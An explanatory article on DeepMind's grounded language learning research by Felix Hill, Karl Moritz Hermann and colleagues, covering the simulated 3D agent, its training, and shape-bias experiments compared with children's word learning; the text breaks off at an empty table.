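# Felix Hill and DeepMind's grounded language learning in simulated 3D worlds

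## Grounding, the simulated world and the agent

In grounded language learning, an artificial intelligence program learns words by connecting them with what it sees and does, not only with other words. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained a neural network to follow written instructions in such a world, such as "pick the pink striped ladder". The network was a situated agent, a program that perceives a world from within and acts there, in this case by moving around and choosing objects. It started with no knowledge of English, ladders or how to walk. It received a reward for choosing the right object and a penalty for choosing a wrong one.

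Felix Hill, who shared first authorship with Karl Moritz Hermann, worked on learning from text before turning to grounded language. According to the biography in the slides of Hill's 2020 lecture *Deep Learning for Language Understanding*, Hill studied pure mathematics at Oxford, then completed a doctorate in computer science at Cambridge on neural networks that learn from text without labelled answers. Hill joined DeepMind in 2016 and worked there on abstract reasoning and on situated models of how people learn and use language.

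Hill, Stephen Clark, Hermann and Phil Blunsom posted the follow-up paper in 2017 as *Understanding Grounded Language Learning Agents*, retitled it *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* in 2019, and presented it to the Cognitive Science Society in 2020 as *Simulating Early Word Learning in Situated Connectionist Agents* ("connectionist" is the psychologists' term for neural-network models). They gave a simpler agent single words instead of phrases and ran experiments adapted from child psychology, including one on shape bias, the tendency to take a new word as naming an object's shape. The experiments hardly changed between the 2019 and 2020 versions, but their stated purpose did. In 2019 they called their aim technological and declined to offer the agent as an accurate model of human word learning, whereas in 2020 they presented it as an imperfect cognitive model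 of infants.

### The symbol grounding problem

Grounding is the connection between words and the things, properties and actions they are about. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that people get the meaning of many words from experiencing the world through sight and the other senses, and that text alone lacks this link. This account fits concrete words like "ladder" better than abstract ones, which have nothing visible to point at.

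The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed this as a problem for AI in 1990. A classical AI program rearranges symbols according to rules. Its programmers know that the symbol LADDER stands for ladders, but it is hard to say what else makes it stand for them. Harnad asked how the meaning could belong to the system itself rather than being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024). He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where looking up an unknown word leads only to more unknown words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) places the classical program in the same position, because it has only strings of symbols and the order in which they follow one another.

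Harnad was building on John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980, a thought experiment about a person who produces correct Chinese answers by following rules but understands none of them. Searle was asking whether a machine could understand anything, and aimed the argument at neural networks as well as rule-based programs. Harnad asked the narrower question of whether the symbols inside a system could be about something, regardless of whether the system understands anything, and thought this question had an answer. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad proposed that sensory representations let a system tell inputs apart and identify them, and that these representations ground a basic set of symbols, which can be combined to produce the rest of the language.

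Philosophers still disagree about how to state the problem. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) describes the traditional problem as how a system whose central part only manipulates syntax could acquire meanings at all, and then looks for a better formulation. The DeepMind papers use a more modest notion of grounding, in which an agent has grounded a word when it can find the thing the word refers to and act on it. Hill and colleagues concede in a footnote that knowing a word's meaning takes more than that.

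Even on the modest reading, contact with the world does not determine what a word means. Suppose somebody says "ladder" while pointing at a pink striped ladder leaning against a wall. The word could name the object, its colour, its stripes, one of its rungs, or the way it leans. Hermann and colleagues take this problem from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that an expression has unlimited possible referents. A learner therefore has to find regularities in a stream of raw input, connect them to both words and its own actions, and remember those connections.

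### Word meanings written by hand

A programmer can get around Quine's difficulty by writing the meanings into the program. The best-known example is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes a simulated robot with a hand and an eye that moved toy blocks around a table and discussed them in typed English. When told to pick up a big red block, the program first found a space for the green block on top of it. It could also answer questions about why it had moved something.

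Winograd wrote the definition of each word as a small piece of program. "Cube" meant a block whose dimensions are equal. "Red" applied to physical objects and meant that the object's colour was the symbol #RED. The scene was a list of statements giving the size, shape, colour and location of every object. Winograd assumed that a robot's eye would provide this information, and entered it as data. So when SHRDLU looked for a red cube, it searched a list for something already labelled red, without using an image.

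Hermann and colleagues object that Winograd had to code the grammar and meaning of every word in advance, and that SHRDLU therefore could not learn new concepts or actions. This is slightly overstated, since in Winograd's sample dialogue the user defines a "steeple" as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program then builds one. But Winograd acknowledged that it was "a bit deceptive" for a system to accept new words so easily. SHRDLU could learn a word this way only when its existing vocabulary already covered the meaning. It could not learn "face", as in the face of a block, because it had no notion of a part of an object that is not an object itself.

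SHRDLU could thus compose new symbols from old ones, the later part of what Harnad described, but its programmer had supplied all the basic symbols. The DeepMind team wanted an agent to learn its basic symbols.

### A world built on a game engine

They ran the experiments in DeepMind Lab, a research platform that uses the engine of the 1999 first-person shooter *Quake III Arena*. *DeepMind Lab* (2016) presents it as a place to study how agents learn from raw pixels in large worlds that they can see only partly at any moment. An agent has to turn and walk to find out what is around it, whereas in the Atari games that DeepMind had used before, it saw a flat screen from outside. *Unity* (2018), which promotes a rival platform, criticizes DeepMind Lab for its decades-old rendering and physics technology and for a relatively large gap between the simulation and the physical world.

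Hermann and colleagues added a language channel, so that a written instruction reaches the agent together with the image. They stocked the world from a fixed inventory:

- 40 shapes, from *ball*, *fork* and *zebra* to *saxophone* and *ice lolly*
- 13 colours
- 9 surface patterns, including plain, chequered, striped and spotted
- 3 shades (light, dark, neutral)
- 3 sizes

Multiplying these together gives 42,120 descriptions, somewhat more than the number of distinct objects, because only 16 of the shapes could change size. An instruction could also identify an object by its room, which the agent could recognise from the floor colour, or by the object next to it. Each episode ran from the instruction until the agent chose an object or reached the time limit. For each one, the software randomly selected the objects, their properties, their positions and the room layout from the options the experimenters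 allowed. The paper puts the number of possible worlds in the billions.

The follow-up paper reduced this to one rectangular room, with the agent starting near the back and two rotating objects at the front. Hill and colleagues used 56 words: 40 for shapes, 10 for colours, and two each for patterns, relative shades and directions. The agent had eight possible movements and 100 time steps to reach an object, and typically needed about 60 actions.

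### One episode

Hermann and colleagues explain their set-up using the example instruction "pick the pink striped ladder". Two connected rooms hold two objects each. The pink striped ladder carries a positive reward. The other three objects are distractors with negative rewards: a solid pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush.

The agent sees only what is in front of it. It may have to cross into the other room, turn towards an object, approach it, and move on if it is the wrong one. An episode can take hundreds of actions that depend on one another. If the agent selects the wrong object, such as the chair, the episode ends with a penalty. The penalty is a single number, which doesn't show which word the agent misunderstood, or whether it misunderstood any.

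Because of the distractors, the agent has to understand more than one word of the instruction. An agent that had learned only "ladder" would have to guess between two ladders, and one that had learned only "pink striped" would have to guess between the ladder and the chair. An agent that ignored colour would still succeed in this room, because only one of the ladders is striped, but it would fail in some later episode where the wrong ladder was striped and blue. A single success is therefore compatible with many readings of a word, which is Quine's problem. The design addresses this by reshuffling the properties, so that over very many episodes most of the wrong readings reduce the agent's reward.

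Rewards ranged from −10 to 10. Where possible, the team balanced them so that an agent choosing at random would average zero, which made it harder to score well without using the instruction.

### From pixels and words to a movement

The network has four connected modules, and training adjusts all of them together.

The vision module receives an image of 84 by 84 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 21,168 numbers. It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and records where each filter's pattern appears. The first of its three layers turns the image into 32 maps of 20 by 20 values, the second into 64 maps of 9 by 9, and the third into 64 maps of 7 by 7. These last maps summarise the view in 3,136 numbers.

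The language module turns each word into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. For most tasks it adds up the embeddings of the words in the instruction. This trains faster but loses word order, so "the red object next to the green object" and "the green object next to the red object" would produce the same result. For instructions where order matters, the team used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads the words in order and updates a running summary after each one. Either way, the output is 128 numbers.

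A mixing module joins the two lists end to end. In the follow-up paper by Hill and colleagues, it also compresses them. The 2020 version describes a layer that maps the 3,136 visual and 128 linguistic numbers to 256. The result goes to another LSTM, which combines it with its own state from the previous step. The agent needs this memory because an object it inspected a moment ago may now be behind it or in the other room.

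The memory outputs a policy and a value estimate. The policy gives a probability for each available movement, and the agent draws its next action from these probabilities. The value estimate is a single number, a prediction of how much reward is still to come.

Before training, the agent's weights are random and each word is only an index in a list, so "ladder" is no more closely related to "chair" than to "pink". The vision module also has no built-in way to distinguish objects from walls. SHRDLU had an entry that linked "red" to a colour, but this agent has to learn any such link by adjusting its weights to connect a word's embedding with whatever its visual filters have learned to detect.

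### Learning from reward

Training searches for the policy that brings in the most reward on average, with later rewards counting for less. Written out, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\lambda^{t} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\lambda$ is a discount between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the episodes that the policy $\pi$ produces. Hermann and colleagues set the discount to 0.99. A reward of 10 that lies 60 steps ahead then counts for about 5.5, and one that lies 200 steps ahead for about 1.3, so walking straight to the ladder beats wandering there. The value estimate predicts the same kind of sum from the agent's current state $s$ onwards:

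$$Val_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\lambda^{k} r_{t+k+1}\;\middle|\;S_t=s\right]$$

Nobody tells the agent which movement was correct. Hill contrasts this with supervised learning, where each example comes with its right answer, in his slides for a Cambridge lecture, *Situated Language Learning with Policy Gradients*. In reinforcement learning, a poor reward indicates that something went wrong in the episode but not what the agent should have done. The simplest remedy in the slides is an algorithm called REINFORCE, which lets the agent act, adds up the reward, and adjusts the weights so that the actions taken become more probable in proportion to that total.

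The DeepMind agents used a refinement, the advantage actor-critic method. The policy is the actor and the value estimate the critic. For each action $a_t$ the algorithm compares the discounted reward that actually followed, $R_t$, with the critic's prediction, and changes the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\left(R_t-Val(s_t)\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The second factor is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. The first determines whether the weights move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. If an untrained agent reaches the right ladder by chance when the critic predicts a reward of 0, the surprise is +10, and every weight that contributed shifts, including those that represent the words "striped" and "ladder". Much later, when the critic predicts 9 from the same position, another success moves the weights very little,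 while a collision with the chair produces a surprise of −19. Training also brings the critic's predictions closer to the actual rewards.

In the 2017 experiments, 32 copies of the agent ran in parallel, each in its own copy of the world, and all updated one shared set of weights for up to 640 million time steps. Hermann and colleagues report that with this initial design the agent failed to learn even fairly simple tasks, because it learned only from the occasional reward for selecting an object and not from what it saw on the way there. They got it to learn words by adding auxiliary objectives, which are extra prediction tasks that the network trains on while also learning from reward.

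## Learning words from reward and prediction

Hermann and colleagues measured how much the auxiliary objectives mattered by teaching agents 59 single words. In each episode, the agent started in a single room at an equal distance from two objects. The one-word instruction referred to a shape, colour, surface pattern, relative size or relative shade, and matched only one object. The agent earned a reward of 1 for selecting that object and −1 for selecting the other. The episode ended after 300 steps if the agent had selected neither.

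The team trained 16 copies of each version of the agent with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, and reported the average of the best five. These averages measure how well a version learned under favourable settings, but not how often it learned. With reward alone, even the best five copies showed no learning after millions of episodes. The version with four auxiliary objectives learned fastest.

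### The four auxiliary objectives

One objective was to predict the next image from the current image and the agent's action. When the agent turns left, for example, an object in front of it should move towards the right of its view. The prediction starts from the output of the agent's vision module, so training on errors in the predicted pixels also adjusts the filters that the agent uses to recognise objects. The prediction also shares weights with the last layer of the policy, so the agent can learn something about its movements even when it receives no reward.

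Another objective was to predict the instruction word from the current view. The network condenses the view $v$ into a list of 128 numbers, $h(v)$, which is as long as a word embedding. It compares this list with the embedding $e_w$ of every word in the vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities:

$$p(w\mid v)=\frac{\exp\left(e_w\cdot h(v)\right)}{\sum_{w'}\exp\left(e_{w'}\cdot h(v)\right)}$$

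The language module uses the same embeddings to read instructions. When the instruction is "ladder", training raises the probability of "ladder" by bringing the word's embedding and the summary of the view closer together. One episode is not enough to determine what the word means, because the room also contains another object. Over many episodes with this instruction, a ladder is always present while the other object changes, so the ladder becomes the best predictor of the word.

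The other two objectives, reward prediction and value replay, come from *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), which Max Jaderberg of the 2017 team wrote with other colleagues. According to the summary in *DARLA* (2017), a paper on transferring skills between environments, the agent stores its observations, actions and rewards. For reward prediction, it takes three consecutive steps from around the time of a reward and predicts the reward at the next step. Value replay further trains the value estimate. Both help the agent learn more from rewards it seldom receives.

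This agent therefore learned words only partly from reward. Predicting the instruction word teaches it which sights go with which words, without any reward. Hermann and colleagues call this unsupervised learning, because nobody labels the images by hand. But the instruction works much like an unreliable label, since it always fits something in the room but not always what the agent is looking at. Reward teaches the agent to walk to the object the word describes and avoid the other one. In their conclusion, the team credit both prediction and the discovery of which actions lead to reward.

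### Success without auxiliary objectives

Hill, Hermann and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Grounded Language Learning Agents*, used a similar agent without any auxiliary objectives. It learned all 40 shape words, and words of several other kinds, from reward alone, which seems to contradict the earlier failure. But the two set-ups differed in several ways:

| | 59-word experiment | Follow-up experiments |
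|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 1 and −1 | 10 and −10 |
| Words | Shapes, colours, patterns, relative sizes, relative shades | Shapes, colours, patterns, relative sizes, relative shades, categories such as animals |
| Vision and language outputs | Joined end to end | Joined, then passed through a linear layer |

The difference in rewards may be smaller than it looks, because the first paper's appendix gives a scale of −10 to 10 for all its simulations. In the later versions of the follow-up, which used 56 words, the agent also had only 100 steps to reach an object. It started near the back of the room, and both objects were at the front.

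Any of these differences could matter. If the agent starts facing both objects, it may bump into one by chance more often and so get more rewards to learn from. A larger reward also produces larger changes to the weights. The researchers did not test the differences one at a time, so neither paper identifies the cause. The follow-up does show that reward alone can teach an agent a few dozen words in a simple room, so the auxiliary objectives, though necessary in the first set-up, are not a general requirement for learning words by acting.

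### Whether known words help with new ones

Even the successful agents needed thousands of episodes before they showed any sign of knowing a word. They probably spent much of this time learning things that have little to do with particular words, such as how to tell objects from walls, how to move in the direction of their gaze, and that the instruction matters.

To test this, Hermann and colleagues taught the same 20 shape words, such as *banana* and *zebra*, to three agents. One started from scratch, one already knew *ball* and *tv*, and one already knew the 20 other shape words in the inventory. All three trained with the four auxiliary objectives. The agent that knew two words learned the new ones notably faster than the agent that knew none, and the agent that knew 20 learned them faster still.

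The first comparison fits the idea that general skills take up much of the early training, since two words give an agent little vocabulary to build on. The team conclude from the second comparison that the agent also uses the words it knows to learn more words. This is less certain, because they describe the earlier training in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, training stopped once an agent averaged a reward of 9.5 out of 10 over 1,000 episodes, or about 97 or 98 correct choices in 100. An agent would probably take longer to reach that level with 20 words than with two, and so would get more practice at seeing and walking. According to the figure caption, however, both agents trained for the same number of steps.

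Training both agents equally would give them the same amount of practice, but the agent with 20 words would still have seen ten times as many shapes. That variety could have improved its visual filters whether or not it learned the shapes' names. An agent that had practised with 20 shapes but learned only two names would help to separate the effect of seeing more shapes from the effect of learning more words.

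### The comparison with children's vocabulary growth

Hermann and colleagues list accelerating vocabulary growth as one way their agent resembles a child. Psychologists have long described a "vocabulary spurt" in the second year, when a child who knows about 50 words is supposed to switch from slow to fast learning. Some have attributed this to the child's sudden insight that things have names.

Ganger and Brent (2004), in *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt*, doubted that most children make such a switch. Earlier researchers had often counted a spurt whenever a child passed a threshold, such as ten new words in two and a half weeks. A child whose learning speeds up gradually will pass that threshold too, and so might a child who has just been to the zoo. Ganger and Brent instead looked at how a child's rate of learning changed with the number of words $x$ that the child already knew. For a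 true spurt, they expected the rate to follow an S-shaped curve,

$$\frac{a}{1+e^{-b(x-c)}}$$

where $a$ is the faster rate that the child settles into, $b$ is how abrupt the change is, and $c$ is the vocabulary size at which it happens. They compared this with a quadratic curve, which can rise steadily but has no switching point. Of 38 children, only five fitted the S-shaped curve better. Ganger and Brent do not dispute that children learn words faster as they get older, only that the change usually comes as a distinct switch.

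Even if word learning does accelerate, old words may not be helping with new ones. McMurray (2007), in *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion*, simulated a learner with 10,000 words of varying difficulty. Every word gained one point at each time step, and the learner knew a word once it had enough points. Most words needed around 4,000 points and few needed far less. The learner acquired 1,481 words in the first 2,600 steps and another 3,966 in the next 600, although no word gained points any faster. Learning accelerated even when each known word made the remaining ones harder. The effect requires only that the learner works on many words at once and that few of them are easy.

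McMurray's argument weakens any inference from the shape of a child's growth curve to how the child learns. It does not account for the result of the agents' speed test, because all three agents faced the same 20 words and differed only in their earlier training. The test is therefore better evidence than a growth curve that earlier learning helps. But with only three starting points, it cannot show whether the benefit comes gradually or in a spurt.

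More recent studies of children have had mixed results. *The Development of Early Phonological Networks* found "rich-get-richer" growth in early vocabulary, in which the links among similar words a child already knew helped predict which words the child learned next. In *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, Frank, Marchman and colleagues (2026) analysed eye movements from 2,555 children and found that recognition of familiar words improves gradually. Children who recognised words quickly at first also tended to gain vocabulary faster. But the researchers found no sign that children whose recognition speed improved more also gained more words, as they would expect if each skill helped improve the other. They caution that they may have had too few repeated measurements per child to detect such a link.

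### Starting with a few words

If knowing a few words makes later ones easier to learn, it should help to start training with a small vocabulary. A curriculum is a training order that starts with few words or simple layouts and adds more once the agent has mastered those. Hill and colleagues tested this with 40 shape words. One agent trained on all 40 in random order from the start. Another began with two words, then moved to five, ten and finally 40, advancing only when it averaged a reward of 9.8 out of 10 over 1,000 consecutive episodes, or about 99 correct choices in 100.

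The agent with the curriculum learned notably faster overall and knew more words after the same amount of training. The team counted a word as known after 50 correct responses in a row. They contrast this result with learning from text alone, where other researchers had struggled to get reliable gains from curricula. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent with only two words to learn meets each in about half of its episodes, and can master seeing and walking while it has little else to learn.

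Hermann and colleagues found that agents learned harder tasks only with a curriculum. In one task, the agent had to fetch an object from the room with a given floor colour. The team divided the training into four lessons, each with a more complex layout or a wider choice of objects and words. Only agents that had solved one lesson could solve the next. As in the word experiments, these results come from the best five of 16 copies, so a few unlucky settings probably don't explain the failures.

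The team also trained an agent on descriptions of increasing length, such as "chair", "striped ladder" and "dark purple toothbrush", sometimes with "object" in place of the shape's name. The agent learned to pick the right object from two, and could then do the same with more distractors.

### One agent for three tasks

Most of these instructions told the agent what to find, while the action stayed the same. To vary the behaviour as well, Hermann and colleagues trained a single agent on three tasks, which came up equally often:

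- **Selection:** pick an object of a given colour, or pick all the objects of that colour.
- **Next to:** pick the object of one colour that is next to an object of another colour.
- **In room:** pick the object of a given colour in the room with a given floor colour.

The instructions used six colours, while the software chose each object's shape at random from all 40. The agent could not tell from the view alone which task to do, so it had to use the instruction. An agent trained from scratch learned all three tasks in a single room, where patches of floor colour stood in for separate rooms, but failed to learn them in two rooms joined by a corridor. When the team moved the agent trained in the single room to this larger layout, it continued to improve and eventually solved the tasks there.

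This agent also had to use word order. A room could hold several red objects and several green ones, with only one red object next to a green one. An agent that recognised both colour words but ignored their order could not identify which of the two adjacent objects to take.

### Phrases the agent had never met

An agent that has learned "red" and "ladder" separately should understand "red ladder" the first time it reads the phrase. Hermann and colleagues tested this zero-shot, using instructions or objects the agent had never met in training and allowing no further learning. They trained one agent on single shape and colour words and most of the two-word phrases, and another on the phrases alone. Both could interpret colour-shape phrases that the team had held back.

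The agent trained only on phrases had the harder problem, since it had to work out what each word contributed before it could recombine the words. Yet it began to generalise after fewer training episodes. The team thinks it learned more from each episode because a phrase contains more information than a single word. This matters for comparisons with people, who seldom hear words in isolation.

The team's description doesn't make clear exactly which phrases they held back. They chose five of the 40 shapes (*ice lolly*, *ladder*, *mug*, *pencil* and *suitcase*) and four of the 13 colours (red, magenta, grey and purple). The full set of shapes and colours gives 520 possible colour-shape phrases. Read literally, the description removes every phrase containing any of the nine chosen words, which leaves 35 × 9 = 315 for training and 205, or 39%, for testing. But then the agent trained only on phrases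 would never have seen "red" or "ladder", and could not have learned what they meant.

The team probably removed only the combinations of a chosen colour with a chosen shape. The agent would then have trained on "blue ladder" and "red chair" and been tested on "red ladder". This gives 5 × 4 = 20 held-out phrases, or about 4% of the total, but the share given in the figure caption is about 10%.

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, repeated the experiment with a split of this kind. They divided ten colours into groups of eight and two, and did the same with ten shapes. Training omitted only the four combinations of a colour and a shape from the groups of two.

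The choice of distractors is another difficulty. In the 2017 tests, both objects matched held-out phrases, so the agent could not succeed by rejecting a combination it already knew. But the software may have drawn the distractor at random from the 19 other held-out combinations. If the target were a red ladder, 16 of those 19 would have a different shape. An agent that ignored colour would choose correctly in those 16 cases and half the time in the other three, scoring about 92%. A high score on such a test would therefore be weak evidence that the agent had combined the two words.

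The language module may also have made the task easier than it sounds. It normally added word embeddings together, so it represented "red ladder" as "red" plus "ladder" and didn't have to learn how to combine colour words with shape words. The rest of the network still had to respond correctly to a sum it had never received, but the embeddings in that sum were familiar.

The 2019 replication addresses both objections. Its agent read the instruction with an LSTM, which has no built-in rule for adding embeddings. The distractors shared either colour or shape with the target, so the agent needed both words. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues still measured 0.97 accuracy on held-out phrases in the 3D world. Agents can therefore combine colours and shapes without an additive encoder, although the result does not show how much addition helped the 2017 agent.

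### Larger and smaller, lighter and darker

Relative terms are different because the agent has to compare two objects. The same mug can be the larger object in one episode and the smaller in the next. Hermann and colleagues trained an agent on "larger" and "smaller" with ten shapes, including televisions, balloons and guitars. Each episode showed two objects of the same shape but different sizes. When tested on five other shapes, such as pencils and ladders, the agent chose the correct object almost every time.

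They ran a similar test with "lighter" and "darker", using pairs such as a light blue object and a dark blue one. The agent trained on seven colours and was then tested on red, magenta, grey and purple. It did significantly better than chance but made mistakes. The team suggest that seven colours may be too few for the agent to work out from the pixels' red, green and blue values what people mean by "lighter" and "darker".

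They take all these tests as evidence that the agent grounds words in abstract meanings and not simply in pixel values. The size test supports this only weakly. When two objects have the same shape and are equally far away, the larger one covers more of the image, whatever that shape is. An agent that had learned to compare the two areas would do well on new shapes without any broader idea of size. The shade test offers no such simple shortcut if the agent relies on colour values that change differently for a new colour.

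## Shape bias, negation and the comparison with children

The DeepMind agents could rule out wrong meanings because the software reshuffled the objects over many episodes. Children often have to guess what a new word means from one example, and the shape bias is one tendency that guides them. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones demonstrated it in 1988. According to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*, they showed three-year-olds a small, blue, U-shaped wooden object, told them, "This is a dax," and then asked which other objects were also daxes. Some had the same shape but a different size, or were made of cloth or sponge. Others matched the dax in size and texture but not in shape. The children applied the word to anything roughly U-shaped, and adults did the same in later experiments.

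### Teaching an agent "dax"

Hill and colleagues adapted this test for their agent. During training, "dax" always referred to a black pencil, and the agent saw no other pencils and nothing else that was black. It could therefore earn its reward by taking "dax" to mean "pencil", "black" or both. At intervals, the researchers switched off learning and gave the agent the instruction "dax" in a room with a blue pencil and a black fork. It had never seen blue objects or forks in training, so it could not rule out either object by knowing another name for it.

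They scored each choice of the pencil as +10 and each choice of the fork as −10, and averaged the scores over 1,000 test episodes. If $p$ is the share of choices that match the dax in shape, the score is

$$10p-10(1-p)=20p-10$$

A score of 0 means no preference, +10 means that the agent always chose by shape, and −10 that it always chose by colour. The result depended on which other words the agent was learning:

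| Other words in training | Preference when tested on "dax" |
|---|---|
| 8 colour words | Strong colour bias |
| 8 shape words and 8 colour words | Colour bias |
| 20 shape words | Shape bias |

The network's design and learning algorithm were the same each time, so the shape bias was not built in, but its cause is less clear. The agent with the shape bias learned more shape words than the one with the mixed vocabulary, and it also learned no colour words. Hill and colleagues write that the larger set was necessary, but they report no agent that learned eight shape words and no colour words, or 20 words of each type.

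Hill and his colleagues suggest that the mixed vocabulary led to a colour bias because the agent receives colour directly in the pixel values, whereas it has to work out shape from how the pixels are arranged. If both are equally useful for earning rewards, the agent learns colour faster.

In 2019, Hill and his colleagues wrote that their simulated world allowed a "faithful replication" of Landau, Smith and Jones's 1988 experiment, and in 2020 they dropped the word "faithful". The 1988 experiment set shape against size and texture, not colour. The children also heard the new name in a single session, whereas the agent learned "dax" over many rewarded episodes.

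Grammar is another difference between the children's task and the agent's. In a typical experiment, as Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues describe it in *Lessons from the Shape Bias*, a child is given a noun for a solid object and has to decide which other objects can take the name. The "a" in "a dax" tells an English-speaking child that the word is a noun. According to a summary of Landau, Jones and Smith's work in *Perception, ontology, and word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1992), by the age of three children extend a new noun for an object by shape but a new adjective by colour or texture. The agent read only "dax", so if it had learned equal numbers of shape and colour words, it had as much reason to treat "dax" as a colour word like "black" as a shape word like "pencil".

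### Layerwise attention

To see how the agent processed different words, Hill and colleagues changed its vision module. Normally, only the last of its three visual layers sends output to the rest of the network. They added layerwise attention, which lets the network draw on all three layers, depending on the instruction word.

The three layers' maps have 530 locations in total. For each location $j$, the modified network computes a list of numbers $T_j$ that is as long as the word's embedding $e$. It then compares the two and gives the location a weight:

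$$a_j=\frac{\exp(T_j\cdot e)}{\sum_{k}\exp(T_k\cdot e)}$$

The weights add up to 1. The network uses them to combine the visual features, so locations with larger weights contribute more to what the agent does next.

After training, the network placed more weight on the lower layers for colour and shade words, and more on the higher layers for shape words. The contrast between word types is more informative than the weight on any one layer, because the first layer has 400 of the 530 locations and would receive about three quarters of the weight even if the network spread its attention evenly.

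This result fits the proposed explanation for the colour bias, since lower layers are closer to the raw pixels. But the researchers measured where a trained agent found its information, not how quickly it could learn to use it. The result matches findings on image classifiers more directly, because earlier studies of convolutional networks had also found simpler features in the lower layers.

Hill and colleagues also compared how active the visual and language pathways were where they join. "Left" and "right" involved much less visual activity than other words. The researchers conclude that direction words are grounded more in action than in vision. A simpler possible explanation is that the agent needs less visual detail to follow "left", because it has to see where the two objects are but not what they are. It may rely no more on its movements than it does for other words.

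The embeddings also fell into groups, with shape words near shape words and colour words near colour words, although nobody had told the agent that these were different types of word.

### Training data or architecture

Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, also at DeepMind, had already found a shape bias in networks that classify images, in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They used Inception, a convolutional network trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. For each test they took a picture of an unfamiliar object and two labelled pictures, one that matched it in shape and one that matched it in colour. They gave the unfamiliar object the label of whichever picture was closer to it in the network's internal features.

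The network chose the shape match 68% of the time on photographs of objects from experiments with children, and 97% of the time on pictures that one of the researchers had collected from the web. One of these tests paired a silver tuning fork with a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. On the scale that Hill and colleagues used for their agent, 68% and 97% would be scores of 3.6 and 9.4.

Hill and colleagues argue that this bias probably came from the training data and not from the convolutional architecture, because ImageNet has many more categories based on shape than on colour. Their agent had a convolutional vision module too, but it preferred colour after two of the three training regimes, which is good evidence that convolutional networks do not automatically prefer shape. The architecture is still relevant, since they say that theirs "naturally promotes a colour bias" when the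 vocabulary is balanced.

The two teams disagree less than this exchange suggests. Ritter and colleagues attributed the shape bias to both the statistics of ImageNet and the way the architecture extracts them. Neither team could measure how much the data and the architecture each contributed, because Ritter and colleagues did not vary the training data and Hill and colleagues did not vary the architecture in this test.

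The strength of a network's shape bias also depends on chance. Ritter and colleagues trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting weights. After training, the copies classified images almost equally well, but their shape bias varied, with a mean of 63% and a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Each copy's bias also rose and fell during training. One network's shape bias is therefore a poor guide to what its architecture or data will generally produce.

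Later researchers compared shape with texture instead of colour. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which the two conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. People usually classified this as a cat, while standard networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify it as an elephant. The same type of network relied much more on shape after the researchers trained it on pictures with textures taken from paintings. Katherine Hermann and colleagues (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that blurring training images or distorting their colours also reduced texture bias.

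These findings support Hill and colleagues' emphasis on training data. They also show why anyone claiming a shape bias has to say which feature shape was compared with. A network can be biased towards shape over colour, as Inception was, and still be biased towards texture over shape.

A learner's senses may also affect its bias. Emile van der Zee and colleagues repeated the 1988 experiment with Gable, a border collie who could fetch 43 objects by name. Scientific American reports that Gable extended "dax" to objects of the same size in all ten trials. After 39 days with the toy at home, he chose by texture instead. This may be because dogs explore objects with their mouths, although a single dog is not much evidence.

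### How children acquire the bias

Psychologists disagree about whether children learn the shape bias from words. On the learned-attention account, a child learns the names of particular balls and cups, then notices that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped. After learning enough such names, the child generalises that things with the same name tend to have the same shape. The child then pays attention to shape when hearing any new name, and so learns names faster.

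In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) tested this by trying to create the bias in children too young to have it. They taught eight 17-month-olds four invented names in weekly sessions over seven weeks. Each name applied to two objects that had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The children then heard a new name for an object they had never seen, and chose among three others, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. They chose the shape match 70% of the time, compared with 34%, about chance, for eight untrained children.

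The training also seemed to help outside the laboratory. According to their parents, the trained children gained an average of 41 object names over eight weeks, while the others gained 14. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

A second experiment with 24 children separated the effect of the names from that of the objects. Children who again learned names for shape-based categories chose the shape match for new names 65% of the time. Children who played with the same objects without hearing names chose it 32% of the time, and those who learned two names for colour-based categories and two for texture-based categories chose it 34% of the time. The general bias therefore required both names and a consistent link between names and shape.

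This resembles the agent's dependence on its vocabulary and is the best evidence that something similar happens in children. But the children with mixed categories developed no general preference, whereas the agent with a mixed vocabulary came to prefer colour. The children also needed only four new names, although they already knew some ordinary words.

On the rival account, children believe that nouns name kinds of things, and they use shape as a cue to what kind of thing an object is. If so, they should also choose by shape when they think about kinds without hearing a name. Diesendruck and Bloom (2003), in *How Specific Is the Shape Bias?*, showed 48 three-year-olds an unfamiliar object and asked them to choose one of three others. Some children heard a name for the object and had to find another with that name. Others had to find one "of the same kind", and the rest one that "goes with"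 it. Each child did this four times, so guessing would average 1.33 shape matches.

| Question | Three-year-olds | Two-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
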